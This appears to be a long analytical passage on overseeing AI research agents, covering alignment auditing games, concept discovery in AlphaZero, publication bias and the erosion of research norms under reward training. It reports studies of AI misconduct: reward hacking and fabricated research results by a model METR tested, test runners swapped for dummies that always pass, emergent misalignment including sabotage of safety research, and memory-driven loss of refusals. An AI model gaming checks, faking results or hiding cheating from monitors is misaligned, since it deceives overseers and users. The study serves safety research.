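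The Oxford post proposes that auditors identify the features that produce an important behaviour, then check after every update whether those features remain. These checks could run far more often than behavioural tests and might catch a change before it affects what the model does. But the post acknowledges that current methods describe a model at one moment, and that researchers lack mature ways to follow a feature through training. The post also concerns safety behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, which are easier to recognise than a preference for certain experiments.

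### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can test whether these methods work with an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and other teams try to discover it. Anthropic ran such a game with human research teams and described it in the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce, so researchers can't easily learn from human teams alone which tools help.

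Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, gave the same game to AI agents, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like. The agent could talk to the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools to examine the model's internal features. It found the hidden goal in 13% of runs, and failed mainly because it fixed on an early hypothesis and stopped looking for others. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

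Access to the model's weights and training data made a large difference. The tools that mattered most for winning were the interpretability tools, which require the weights, and a tool that searches the training data by meaning. An auditor who could only chat with the model would have had neither. Anthropic also notes that the success rates may be too high, because it developed the agents on the same game it tested them on, and that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise by accident.

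In AuditBench, by contrast, the most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, which requires no access to its internals. The two results may differ because the planted behaviours and the training methods differed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the training method strongly affected how easy a model was to audit, and that models trained on synthetic documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. An agent trained on its own rollouts has learned from something closer to demonstrations, so it may be harder to audit.

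The auditing games are partly encouraging for overseers of research agents, who usually have a suspicion to test, such as whether the agent favours filtering, and don't have to search through every preference a model might have. But a planted goal is usually a single strong and odd tendency, whereas a research preference may be a slight leaning towards an approach that any sensible researcher might also choose.

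### Chess concepts that people did not have

The most complete example of people learning judgment from a model's internals comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes, simple statistical models that try to predict a known concept from a network's activity, and found that the probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts once the network was trained. But a probe can find only concepts that the researcher has already named.

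Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people had not named. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and some that it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activity that separates them:

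minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for all t ≤ T

Here *zₜ⁺* and *zₜ⁻* are the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred continuation and of a rejected one, and *T* is the length of the continuation. The vector *v* represents the concept. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, keeps the vector simple by making most entries zero.

The researchers filtered the candidate concept vectors in two steps. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving a concept and trained it on examples of that concept. They kept the concept only if the training helped that version on positions it had not seen, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped concepts that patterns from grandmasters' games could explain as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games, which removed another 27.1% of those left.

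Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts. Each attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and then attempted new puzzles involving the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on 8 of the concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

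In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

Only four grandmasters took part, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. None of the grandmasters studied unrelated puzzles for comparison, so some of the improvement could have come from learning to look for strange moves in general. The researchers did make such a comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved significantly more after training on examples of a concept than on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

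The method also doesn't produce a written description of a concept. Schut and colleagues tried to describe some concepts in words, but warned that their descriptions might be incomplete. The grandmasters learned from examples alone.

### From chess to research

Research agents lack several things that made the chess study possible. AlphaZero's search tree records the continuations it rejected, with an estimate of how good each one was, while a research agent's log mostly contains the experiments it ran. Paired-choice tests could partly fill this gap. The overseer could record the model's internal activity while it reads each pair of proposals, then use the same optimisation as the chess study to look for a direction that separates the chosen proposals from the rejected ones. The overseer could then strengthen that direction inside the network and see whether the agent's choices shift.

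Checking whether the concept is any good would be much harder. The grandmasters' scores measured how often they agreed with AlphaZero, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero plays better than any person. Agreement with a research agent would not mean much, since its judgment may be worse than the overseer's. The overseer would have to run the experiments the concept recommends, each of which would take hours, and some research directions have no score that could show whether the concept is good.

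The researchers also had plenty of uniform data in chess, comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones using 17,184 positions that all had the same format and rules. Research proposals can differ in subject, length and wording as well as in the judgment behind them, so a direction that separates chosen from rejected proposals might capture writing style. The overseer could guard against this by rewriting each proposal several ways and keeping only the directions that still separate the two groups.

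An overseer might still learn the way the grandmasters did, without extracting any concepts, by studying 50 pairs of proposals along with the agent's choices and then trying to predict its choices on 50 new pairs. If the predictions improve, the overseer has learned something about the agent's judgment, even if they can't put it into words, and will more easily notice choices that don't fit it.

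## Does an agent's own experience escape human curation?

Unlike AlphaZero, a research agent has read a great deal of human writing before it runs its first experiment. Its judgment could stay close to what people wrote, with a few corrections, or what it learns from experiments could gradually replace what it learned from reading.

### What curation keeps and what it loses

A finding about data filtering passes through several people before a model learns from it. The researcher decides whether to write it up. Reviewers ask for a missing comparison or reject the paper. After publication, other groups try the method and sometimes report that it fails. Teachers and textbook writers then choose the few findings that students need. This human curation removes many errors, and a claim in a textbook has usually survived more checks than one in a new preprint.

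Curation also removes many sound results because they are negative. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects evidence from several fields. Among standard psychology papers, 96% reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for Registered Reports, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. In a set of publicly funded experiments, researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. Machine learning has a similar problem. In a review of 82 articles on machine-learning methods for equations of fluid flow, 93% claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

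Suppose 40 separate groups had run the 40 trials in the filtering example, and every group with a positive result published it, but only a third of the others did. Filtering helped in 12 of 20 trials, so the literature would contain 12 successes and about 2.7 failures, a success rate of 82% instead of 60%. The success rate for architecture changes would appear to be 43% instead of 20%. A model that learned from these papers would overrate both kinds of change. It would also estimate that filtering was about twice as likely to help as an architecture change, when it was three times as likely in the trials.

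Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, calls the general form of this distortion the null result gap:

Δ = Pr[C(h) = 1 | h ∈ L] − Pr[h ∈ T | h ∈ L]

Here *L* is the published literature, *C(h)* = 1 means the literature presents hypothesis *h* as successful, and *T* is the set of hypotheses that are true or replicate. In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses appear successful and about 36% of 100 sampled studies replicated, so Δ is roughly 0.56. Chauhan treats this as an order-of-magnitude estimate. A failed replication doesn't prove the original study wrong, and fields that test claims more strictly may have a much smaller gap. Chauhan gives no estimate for machine learning.

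Correction is also slow. Psychologists spent years building on ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, before a large multi-laboratory replication found little support for it. Chauhan points out that an agent searching only the earlier papers would find a coherent, positive account. It is less clear how much of this bias a model absorbs from its training text. Lee proposes testing this by having models predict the outcomes of several hundred finished clinical trials from what was known at the start, but has not run the test.

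Papers also leave out much of what a researcher needs to know to repeat the work. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and found that the papers' text fully specified only 45.4% of them. Missing settings, such as learning rates, made up about a quarter of the gaps. Researchers usually pass on this tacit knowledge by working together.

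For research judgment, the most important loss is the record of choices. A published paper describes the approach that worked. Researchers also had reasons for abandoning other approaches, but Liu and colleagues point out that publication discards these decisions. A model that learns from papers can learn which directions succeeded but has to infer how people chose them. Fashion makes this harder. If a popular method has 300 papers and a neglected rival has three, the model may treat the difference as a sign of merit, when it partly reflects what reviewers found exciting that year.

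### Learning without the filter

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They distinguish human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before seeing its results, from grounded rewards, which measure what the action did. For example, an expert who approves an agent's plan to filter training data is prejudging it, while training a model on the filtered data and measuring its accuracy gives a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton argue that relying on prejudgement limits the agent to strategies that its human raters can appreciate.

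Silver and Sutton give the example of an agent trained only on human thought from 1,000 years ago, which might explain physical events in theistic terms. People got beyond such ideas by running experiments, and they argue that an agent that can't do the same becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton has since cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

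The argument holds up well for unpublished negative results. The 40-trial agent's log contains all 24 failures, and nobody had to decide that they were worth writing up. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 runs by AI agents on a benchmark of research tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost. Publishing only the successful runs would have left out the work that made up most of that cost.

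A developer can still filter out an agent's failures by training it only on successful attempts. Keeping the failures has a drawback too. On five open-ended tasks, Liu and colleagues gave agents a record of what earlier runs had tried and abandoned. The record sped up progress, but it could also keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the earlier runs.

Curation also lets developers control what a model learns to value, and they lack that control when an agent learns from its own experience. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 LessWrong sequence about agents that keep learning after release, raises this concern. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. After release, the agent learns from whatever work its users give it, and by default nobody selects that work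 with alignment in mind. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time when their employer rewards billable hours. For a research agent, the equivalent pressure would be towards whatever raises the score, which may or may not make its reporting less honest.

The worry is about future agents, since current ones learn rather little on the job. The post's writers think that much depends on whether updates are legible and whether there is a limit to how far the agent can drift from the version the developer tested. If the agent stores what it learned as text, a filter can examine both what it saw and what it kept. People can then restore curation to a lesson library by reviewing its cards. For example, an overseer can reject a card that rests on two trials, or ask for a third. Training on rollouts, by contrast, leaves no written conclusions to review.

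### Results that agents read through what they already know

Experience can replace inherited beliefs only if agents revise those beliefs when results contradict them. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether agents do this on 18 multiple-choice questions in biology, each with a dataset of gene activity in single cells. They made altered copies of each dataset. In one they shuffled the cells and genes without changing the evidence, in another they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in a third they reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option. A statistic chosen in advance confirmed that each edit had the intended effect. They then ran the same agents on every copy.

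Three agents running Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence pointed to a different answer, they followed it in only 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene that was the original answer. The agent noted that the gene was missing and chose it anyway, as "the only option left".

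Most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, and agents were only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary (67%). So the agents probably didn't keep old answers mainly because they distrusted data that contradict well-known biology, as a scientist might.

To find out whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in ten of the questions. Without data, the agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, because they could no longer answer from memory. With data, they did about as well as before, and they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The agents could analyse the data but often let prior knowledge decide the answer when the names were visible. Hiding the names also removes other clues, so prior knowledge may not be the only cause.

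A model may have memorised the answers to these questions, but not the result of an agent's own trial 14. On four synthetic genetics problems, where the agents had little to remember, their answers changed with the data about as consistently as repeated runs agreed with each other, but were often wrong. An agent's own experience may therefore matter most on subjects the literature has neglected and least on familiar ones such as data filtering.

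An overseer could adapt the test to lessons. One copy of the agent would write a lesson from the 40 results, with filtering and architecture changes labelled "method A" and "method B". A second copy would get the same results with the real names, and two more would get the reversed results, one with names and one without. If the copies without names recommend whichever method did better, but both copies with names recommend filtering, the agent's lesson comes mostly from its reading, even if it cites the runs carefully. The test works only on summaries of results, because an agent that opens the code will see which method is which.

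Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found a similar problem in a study of more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific domains. Based on a language model's labels of the reasoning steps, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it in 68% of the transcripts, and never revised a belief in 71%. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around the model for 1.5%, though the study compared only two versions of that software. Giving agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs helped with routine workflows, but on the hardest tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, only a nearly complete solution helped. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

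### Where people still shape the result

People influence what an agent learns from its own experiments in at least six ways, and the table shows how many of these remain in three kinds of research. The first column describes studies such as Chen and colleagues', where software scores each method on a benchmark, and Anthropic's April 2026 study of weak-to-strong training. The second describes Faraday, which learned by reproducing figures from published papers. The third is partly a projection, because in nearly all the work described so far, people gave the agent at least a problem or a research area.

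| Human input | Fixed-metric study | Figure replication | Agent that sets its own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model that interprets the outcomes | Remains | Remains, though training on rollouts changes it | Remains, and also suggests the questions |
| Choice of tasks | Remains: people pick the problems | Remains: people pick the papers | Mostly gone |
| Metric | Remains: people define the score | Remains: the score depends on likeness to a published figure | The agent picks its own measure, or a model judges the work |
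| Grader built from human papers | Mostly gone: software computes the score | Remains: a model writes the grading guides from the papers | Only if the developer adds a reviewer |
| Harness | Remains: time limits, tools, leaderboard | Remains: one hour, and no writing code | Remains: budget and tools |
| Human language of the lessons | Remains in the agents' shared findings | Remains in the transcripts, but not in what the weights learn | Remains if the agent keeps a lesson library |

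Figure replication only partly escapes human curation. The target is a figure that reviewers accepted, so the agent would be rewarded for matching it even if the original result was due to luck. But the paper seldom explains everything needed to produce the figure, and Falck and colleagues chose replication partly because the agent has to explore to fill in the missing details. An agent trained this way could learn some of the practical knowledge that papers omit.

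The harness can affect what the agent concludes without anyone intending it. If every trial has to finish in 30 minutes, a method that needs three hours to show a benefit will always fail. The agent will learn that the method doesn't work, which is true only for 30-minute trials. An auditor can discover this by reading the time limit in the configuration file. A scope field that includes the limit would make this easier.

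The wording of a lesson matters because a term like "filtering" brings with it what researchers have already written about filtering. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thinking and expect agents to find more efficient ones, though they acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. Lessons written in human language keep the agent's experience closer to human categories, which helps an overseer even if it limits the agent.

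An agent that sets its own questions has the fewest human inputs, but its choices are no less human, because its first ideas come from the pretrained model and so inherit the gaps and fashions of the literature. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites work in which research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. The agents in Anthropic's April study also converged on a few ideas when nobody assigned them directions. Removing the task list mainly removes the human input that an auditor could most easily inspect, since a person can read a task list or a scoring formula but can detect a pretrained model's leanings only through its behaviour.

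Enough experience might eventually outweigh those leanings. AlphaProof generated about 1,000 proofs for every human proof it started with, and a program could check each one exactly. Faraday's entire training used at most about 53,000 rollouts, and a language model judged them. Silver and Sutton also note that experience and human data are not exact opposites. A dog, for example, learns entirely from experience, but much of that experience is of people. In their proposal, people still shape what an agent learns from experience, because a user's goals and feedback determine which measurements count as reward.

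### Evidence that only the operator holds

Suppose an auditor from outside the company that runs the agents examines two agents that both start with filtering. The first learned this from papers. The auditor can find the papers that recommend filtering, check whether they used strong baselines and whether anyone has replicated them, and ask researchers who disagree. She doesn't need to know which papers the model read, so she can do this even if the developer doesn't disclose its training data. The evidence has all the faults of published work, but many people have already examined it and nobody controls every copy.

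The second agent learned to filter by running 40 private trials. The auditor can check this judgment only against the logs, which the agent's operator holds. The operator may refuse to share them, may have deleted them to save storage, or may share only 40 of 60 trials. The auditor could repeat the experiments, but she would need the same data and the same small language model, and the operator may consider both confidential. Her own trials could show that filtering works, but not that the agent learned this from its private trials.

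In their study of open-ended research, Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code their agents had committed, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had begun with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. The researchers could establish this because they ran the agents themselves and had access to the logs. Someone with only the two finished papers would have had to take the papers on trust.

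A well-organised log makes an outside check easier. In one experiment in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only planned its work cycled through hypotheses, tests and evidence without ever stating a belief and revising it. Under the paper's protocol, the agent records how strongly it believes each hypothesis and ties every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. The agent assigns these beliefs itself, so the record shows what it claimed to believe at each stage.

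Liu and colleagues propose storing each project as four linked parts: the claims and reasoning, the code, a tree of everything the researchers tried (including dead ends), and the raw results. An operator could give an auditor's agent the first two and withhold the results, so that the agent would have to reproduce the numbers itself. This would catch a result that the code doesn't produce, but it wouldn't reveal that an operator had left trials out of the tree unless the software had sent each entry to an outside party when the trial ran.

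Even a complete log can't show whether the agent would have changed its answer on different data. Zhang and Li prove that an agent that would have kept its answer could have left the same log. To find out, the auditor has to rerun the agent on altered data, so she needs access to the agent as well as its records. If the judgment is in the weights, she also needs the version of the model that made the choice.

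Outsiders may have the least access to the agents that learn the most. The continual-learning post describes it as plausible that companies will keep agents with unlimited, opaque updates mostly internal, release tested snapshots to the public, and give only trusted partners working on hard research problems access to the internal agents. Those agents' judgment would differ most from the published literature, and one company would hold the evidence for it.

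Private experience can also enter the public literature. If an agent writes papers based on its own runs, other researchers will cite them and developers will train new models on them. Chauhan warns that the null result gap could grow with each cycle if the papers report successes without the failures behind them. An auditor who finds three recent papers favouring filtering would then have to check whether their evidence is public or whether all three rest on the same company's logs.

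## Do research norms from human writing survive training on results?

An outside auditor who can't see an agent's logs has to trust that the agent followed the ordinary rules of research. Models learn those rules from human writing, such as textbooks that explain why test data must stay apart from training data and published reviews in which reviewers ask for missing controls. If a developer then trains a model on the model's own results, the reward may not depend on whether the model followed the rules.

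### Five norms under pressure

A research norm is a rule about how to get a result, and it applies whatever the result is. Five norms matter most when an agent runs its own experiments. The last column of the table assumes the reward depends only on the result the agent reports.

| Norm | What it requires | How the reward works against it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting | Describing what the agent did and found, including doubts | A confident claim earns at least as much as a hedged one |
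| Fair baselines | Tuning the comparison method as carefully as the new one | A neglected baseline makes the gain look larger |
| Controls | Running a version that differs only in the factor under test | A control uses up budget and may shrink the claimed effect |
| Keeping test data apart | Making every choice before looking at the test score | Choosing by test score picks out lucky scores |
| Publishing failures | Recording the trials that did not work | A failed trial earns nothing, and writing it up takes time |

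Human writing teaches these norms unevenly. A model's training text includes textbook advice on baselines, but also papers like those on fluid flow, where most claims to beat the standard method relied on weak baselines. The model therefore starts with a strict rule it can state and looser habits it has seen succeed. Training on results could strengthen the habits while leaving the model able to state the rule, so an overseer who quizzed it on good practice might not notice the change.

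### A clean run that loses

Suppose an agent must choose a filter for the training data of a small language model. The agent's reward is the accuracy it reports on a test set of 1,000 questions, and without a filter the model gets 70% right. In the clean run, the agent compares filters on separate data, finds one that raises true accuracy to 71%, and scores it once on the test set. In the tuned run, the agent tries 20 filters that make no real difference, scores them all on the test set, and reports the best score.

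At a true accuracy of 70%, a score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or 2.7 points, above the true value.

| | Clean run | Tuned run |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy with the chosen filter | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Average reported score (the reward) | 71.0% | 72.7% |
| Average score on fresh questions | 71.0% | 70.0% |

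The tuned run earns the higher reward about 85% of the time. If a GRPO group contains two runs of each kind and every run gets the average score for its kind, the clean runs have an advantage of −1 and the tuned runs +1. These advantages would be the same if the gap were 17 points instead of 1.7.

Real scores would be correlated, since the models would get many of the same questions right. But even with a correlation of 0.8, tuning would add 1.2 points on average, more than the real improvement in the clean run.

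Training makes an agent more likely to score, adjust and score again because that sequence preceded high rewards, whether or not the agent intends to cheat. Competition for a score can lead to similar behavior even without training, as in Chen and colleagues' study, where agents kept rerunning a method in the hope of a luckier result.

A developer could protect the norm about test data by computing the reward on fresh questions, where the clean run does better. This would do little for honest reporting or publishing failures, because scores on fresh questions measure the filter, not the write-up.

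### Cheating by a current model

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. METR (2026) found a lot of it when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, as cheating. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

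METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Sol's estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does. The estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when METR discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Readers can learn little about a model's ability from such a score unless they know which successes were honest.

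The trade publication R&D World quotes OpenAI's documentation as acknowledging "instances of the model [Sol] cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in agentic coding the new models go beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, but neither document compares Sol before and after that training, so they don't show that rewards taught it to cheat. METR adds that its prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

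METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to see. OpenAI had refrained from training against the model's chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. An overseer who sees breaches of research norms decline during training has the same reason to worry, and needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

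### Does breaking one norm weaken the others?

An agent that learns to tune on test data might also become less honest in general. The concern comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broadly bad behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), models trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws began to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects.

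In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same effect from reward hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the design and reproduce it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The coding tasks had flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem, for example by exiting before the tests ran. Because the model might not find these tricks by itself, the researchers either described them in the prompt or first trained it on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that explained them. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests. Anthropic's models learned the tricks and then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, for instance by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users.

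Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, used four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Nearly all learned to hack when the prompt described the tricks, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. The average rate of misaligned behaviour across the tests was 4% to 6% in the most misaligned runs with prompts, and 6% to 13% in the runs with synthetic documents where the model learned to hack. Most of the increase came from one test, in which a trading assistant can invent a compliance violation by a human manager to get its programme expanded. One 7-billion-parameter model did so 65% of the time.

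They also found that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a higher KL penalty still learned to hack, but its chain of thought more often described an ordinary attempt to solve the problem. Developers often add this penalty to discourage a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. Here it seems to have preserved the language of honest work better than honest behaviour. Someone reading such a transcript would think the model was working honestly.

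In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a more varied set of coding tasks, without telling them about any tricks, and found almost no wider misalignment. Both models learned to hack. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and in some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. On six tests of misbehaviour such as sabotage, the scores stayed near zero, except for one fault that Kimi had before training. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov think reinforcement learning taught the models a set of tricks without changing their general character, but acknowledge that their training may have been too weak.

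A set of tricks is enough to damage research norms. The tricks carried over to some new tasks, including one that tested whether the model could speed up a calculation by obtaining more processors. The model instead did the long calculations before the timer started and reused the answers. A research agent that did this would report a speed-up that didn't exist, even if it was polite and refused every harmful request.

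Yudelson and Ivanov also came close to testing whether a model keeps following a stated norm when breaking it is rewarded. Partway through training, they added a prompt that forbade reward hacking in the strongest terms and called it a sign of a broken model. The hacking rate dropped but soon rose again with the prompt still in place, and the model's reasoning never mentioned the prohibition. The model had already learned to hack before they added the prompt, so a norm might last longer if the developer states it from the start.

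Narrow training sometimes changes a model's behavior more broadly because the broad change is easier to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn to behave badly in only one area, but that behaving badly in general fits the training data better and is more stable. If research norms are linked in a similar way, training a model to break one could weaken the others, though the paper did not study research conduct.

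### Training data with nothing wrong in it

Curating the training data may not be enough to protect the norms. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they generated. In one method, a single model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. All the models became less safe on standard tests of harmful requests. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training for 200 steps and tested every ten, safety declined gradually, although the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

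Another agent, trained to operate a computer on tasks chosen from its own recent failures, lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions. It also began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided. Shao and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting. Research norms could fade in the same way. If no training task rewards an agent for running controls, the agent may gradually stop running them, even if it never gained from skipping them.

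Data can also carry a trait that no reader would find in it. In the original 2025 study of subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes developed the same obsession. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also reports that later researchers found the effect in a small Gemma model.

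If the effect extends to research conduct, a developer who trained a new agent on a careless agent's logs could pass on the carelessness even after deleting every careless passage. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small adapter instead of the full weights. It focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Even if the paper is right, agents trained with adapters, as Faraday was, could be susceptible.

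### When memory weakens a norm

Norms can also weaken when the weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, even though the strategies were about fixing bugs and included no reason to help attackers.

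Shao and colleagues' finding that the strategies lowered the refusal rate may be compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents mostly ignore the content of their written advice. Shao and colleagues compared the strategies with no memory, so any long block of coding notes might have lowered the rate by making the request look like routine work. Comparing the strategies with unrelated notes of the same length would show whether the content mattered.

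In their other memory experiment, the content clearly mattered. They wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as Gemini-2.5-Pro copied whatever had earned good feedback, even where it harmed the user or the business. A medical agent whose records showed that reassurance earned high ratings told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The same models never did this without the memory. The researchers wrote the histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the 60% doesn't measure how often ordinary experience would mislead an agent.

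They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own memory. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, and its safety collapsed at round 60. This was one simulation with ten test questions at each check, but it shows how a single rewarded incident can become a rule. The agents at Arcadia Impact that resubmitted the same text to noisy judges were in a similar position. A lesson such as "resubmitting raises the score" would be accurate and well supported by the log, but following it would break the norm against picking lucky results.

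### How an accurate lesson can change what an agent values

Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that memory can change how an agent applies its values even if the values themselves stay the same, because new beliefs about the world can change what those values require. Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. Similarly, an agent that values honesty towards people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, and begin to apply the value very differently.

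The argument also applies to research norms. Suppose an agent believes that it must keep test data separate, and then stores the lesson "this benchmark is only for internal ranking." The agent still holds the norm, but now has a reason to think it doesn't cover this benchmark. Herd doubts that developers can neatly distinguish such lessons from useful ones, since agents need to learn which rules apply where. An overseer searching the stored lessons for bad values would find only an ordinary statement about a benchmark.

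Herd's evidence from current systems is mostly anecdotes, such as chatbots with memory that claim to be self-aware, and he says he hasn't tried to reproduce them. He suggests testing the idea in text-based environments with simple agents that wouldn't have to be very competent.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat several separate values as cases of one simpler value, as when a person moves from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism. The post expects conflicts between goals to be one trigger. A research agent would meet such conflicts constantly, because controls and careful baselines take time it could spend raising the score. It might conclude that all research norms exist to speed up discovery, and then skip those that slow it down. Until recently, a model lost any such conclusion at the end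 of the session, but an agent with memory can save it and act on it in every later project. The post says that several other researchers disagree with its view on whether agents will reflect on their goals in this way.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by Alex Mallen, explains how some bad values might spread among many instances of an AI that share a memory. If one instance develops a long-term wish to influence events, it has a motive to write notes that will pass the wish on to later instances. Most other values don't create this motive, so a rare value of this kind could become common. Mallen also says that many such values are dangerous, and that testing before release may miss the problem because it develops through a long chain of memories. He calls the risk speculative, since nobody has seen a clear example.

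This argument doesn't fit bad research habits well, because preferring weak baselines doesn't make an agent want to pass that preference on. Such habits could spread more simply, through a lesson library that many agents share. If the library keeps lessons that preceded high scores, it will retain shortcuts that raise scores and lose norms that lower them, even if no agent wants this. The overseer can therefore learn more from the rule for keeping lessons than from any agent's motives.

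### What could keep the norms in place

Norms that a model learns before it is trained on rewards may slow the damage from bad rewards. When *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward models for wrong answers, models with earlier safety training became much less misaligned than models trained only to be helpful. But knowing the norms may also help the damage spread. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, suggest that models become broadly misaligned because human text has taught them to associate reward hacking with bad character. A model that didn't know cheating was wrong would have less reason to generalise from cheating to other wrongs.

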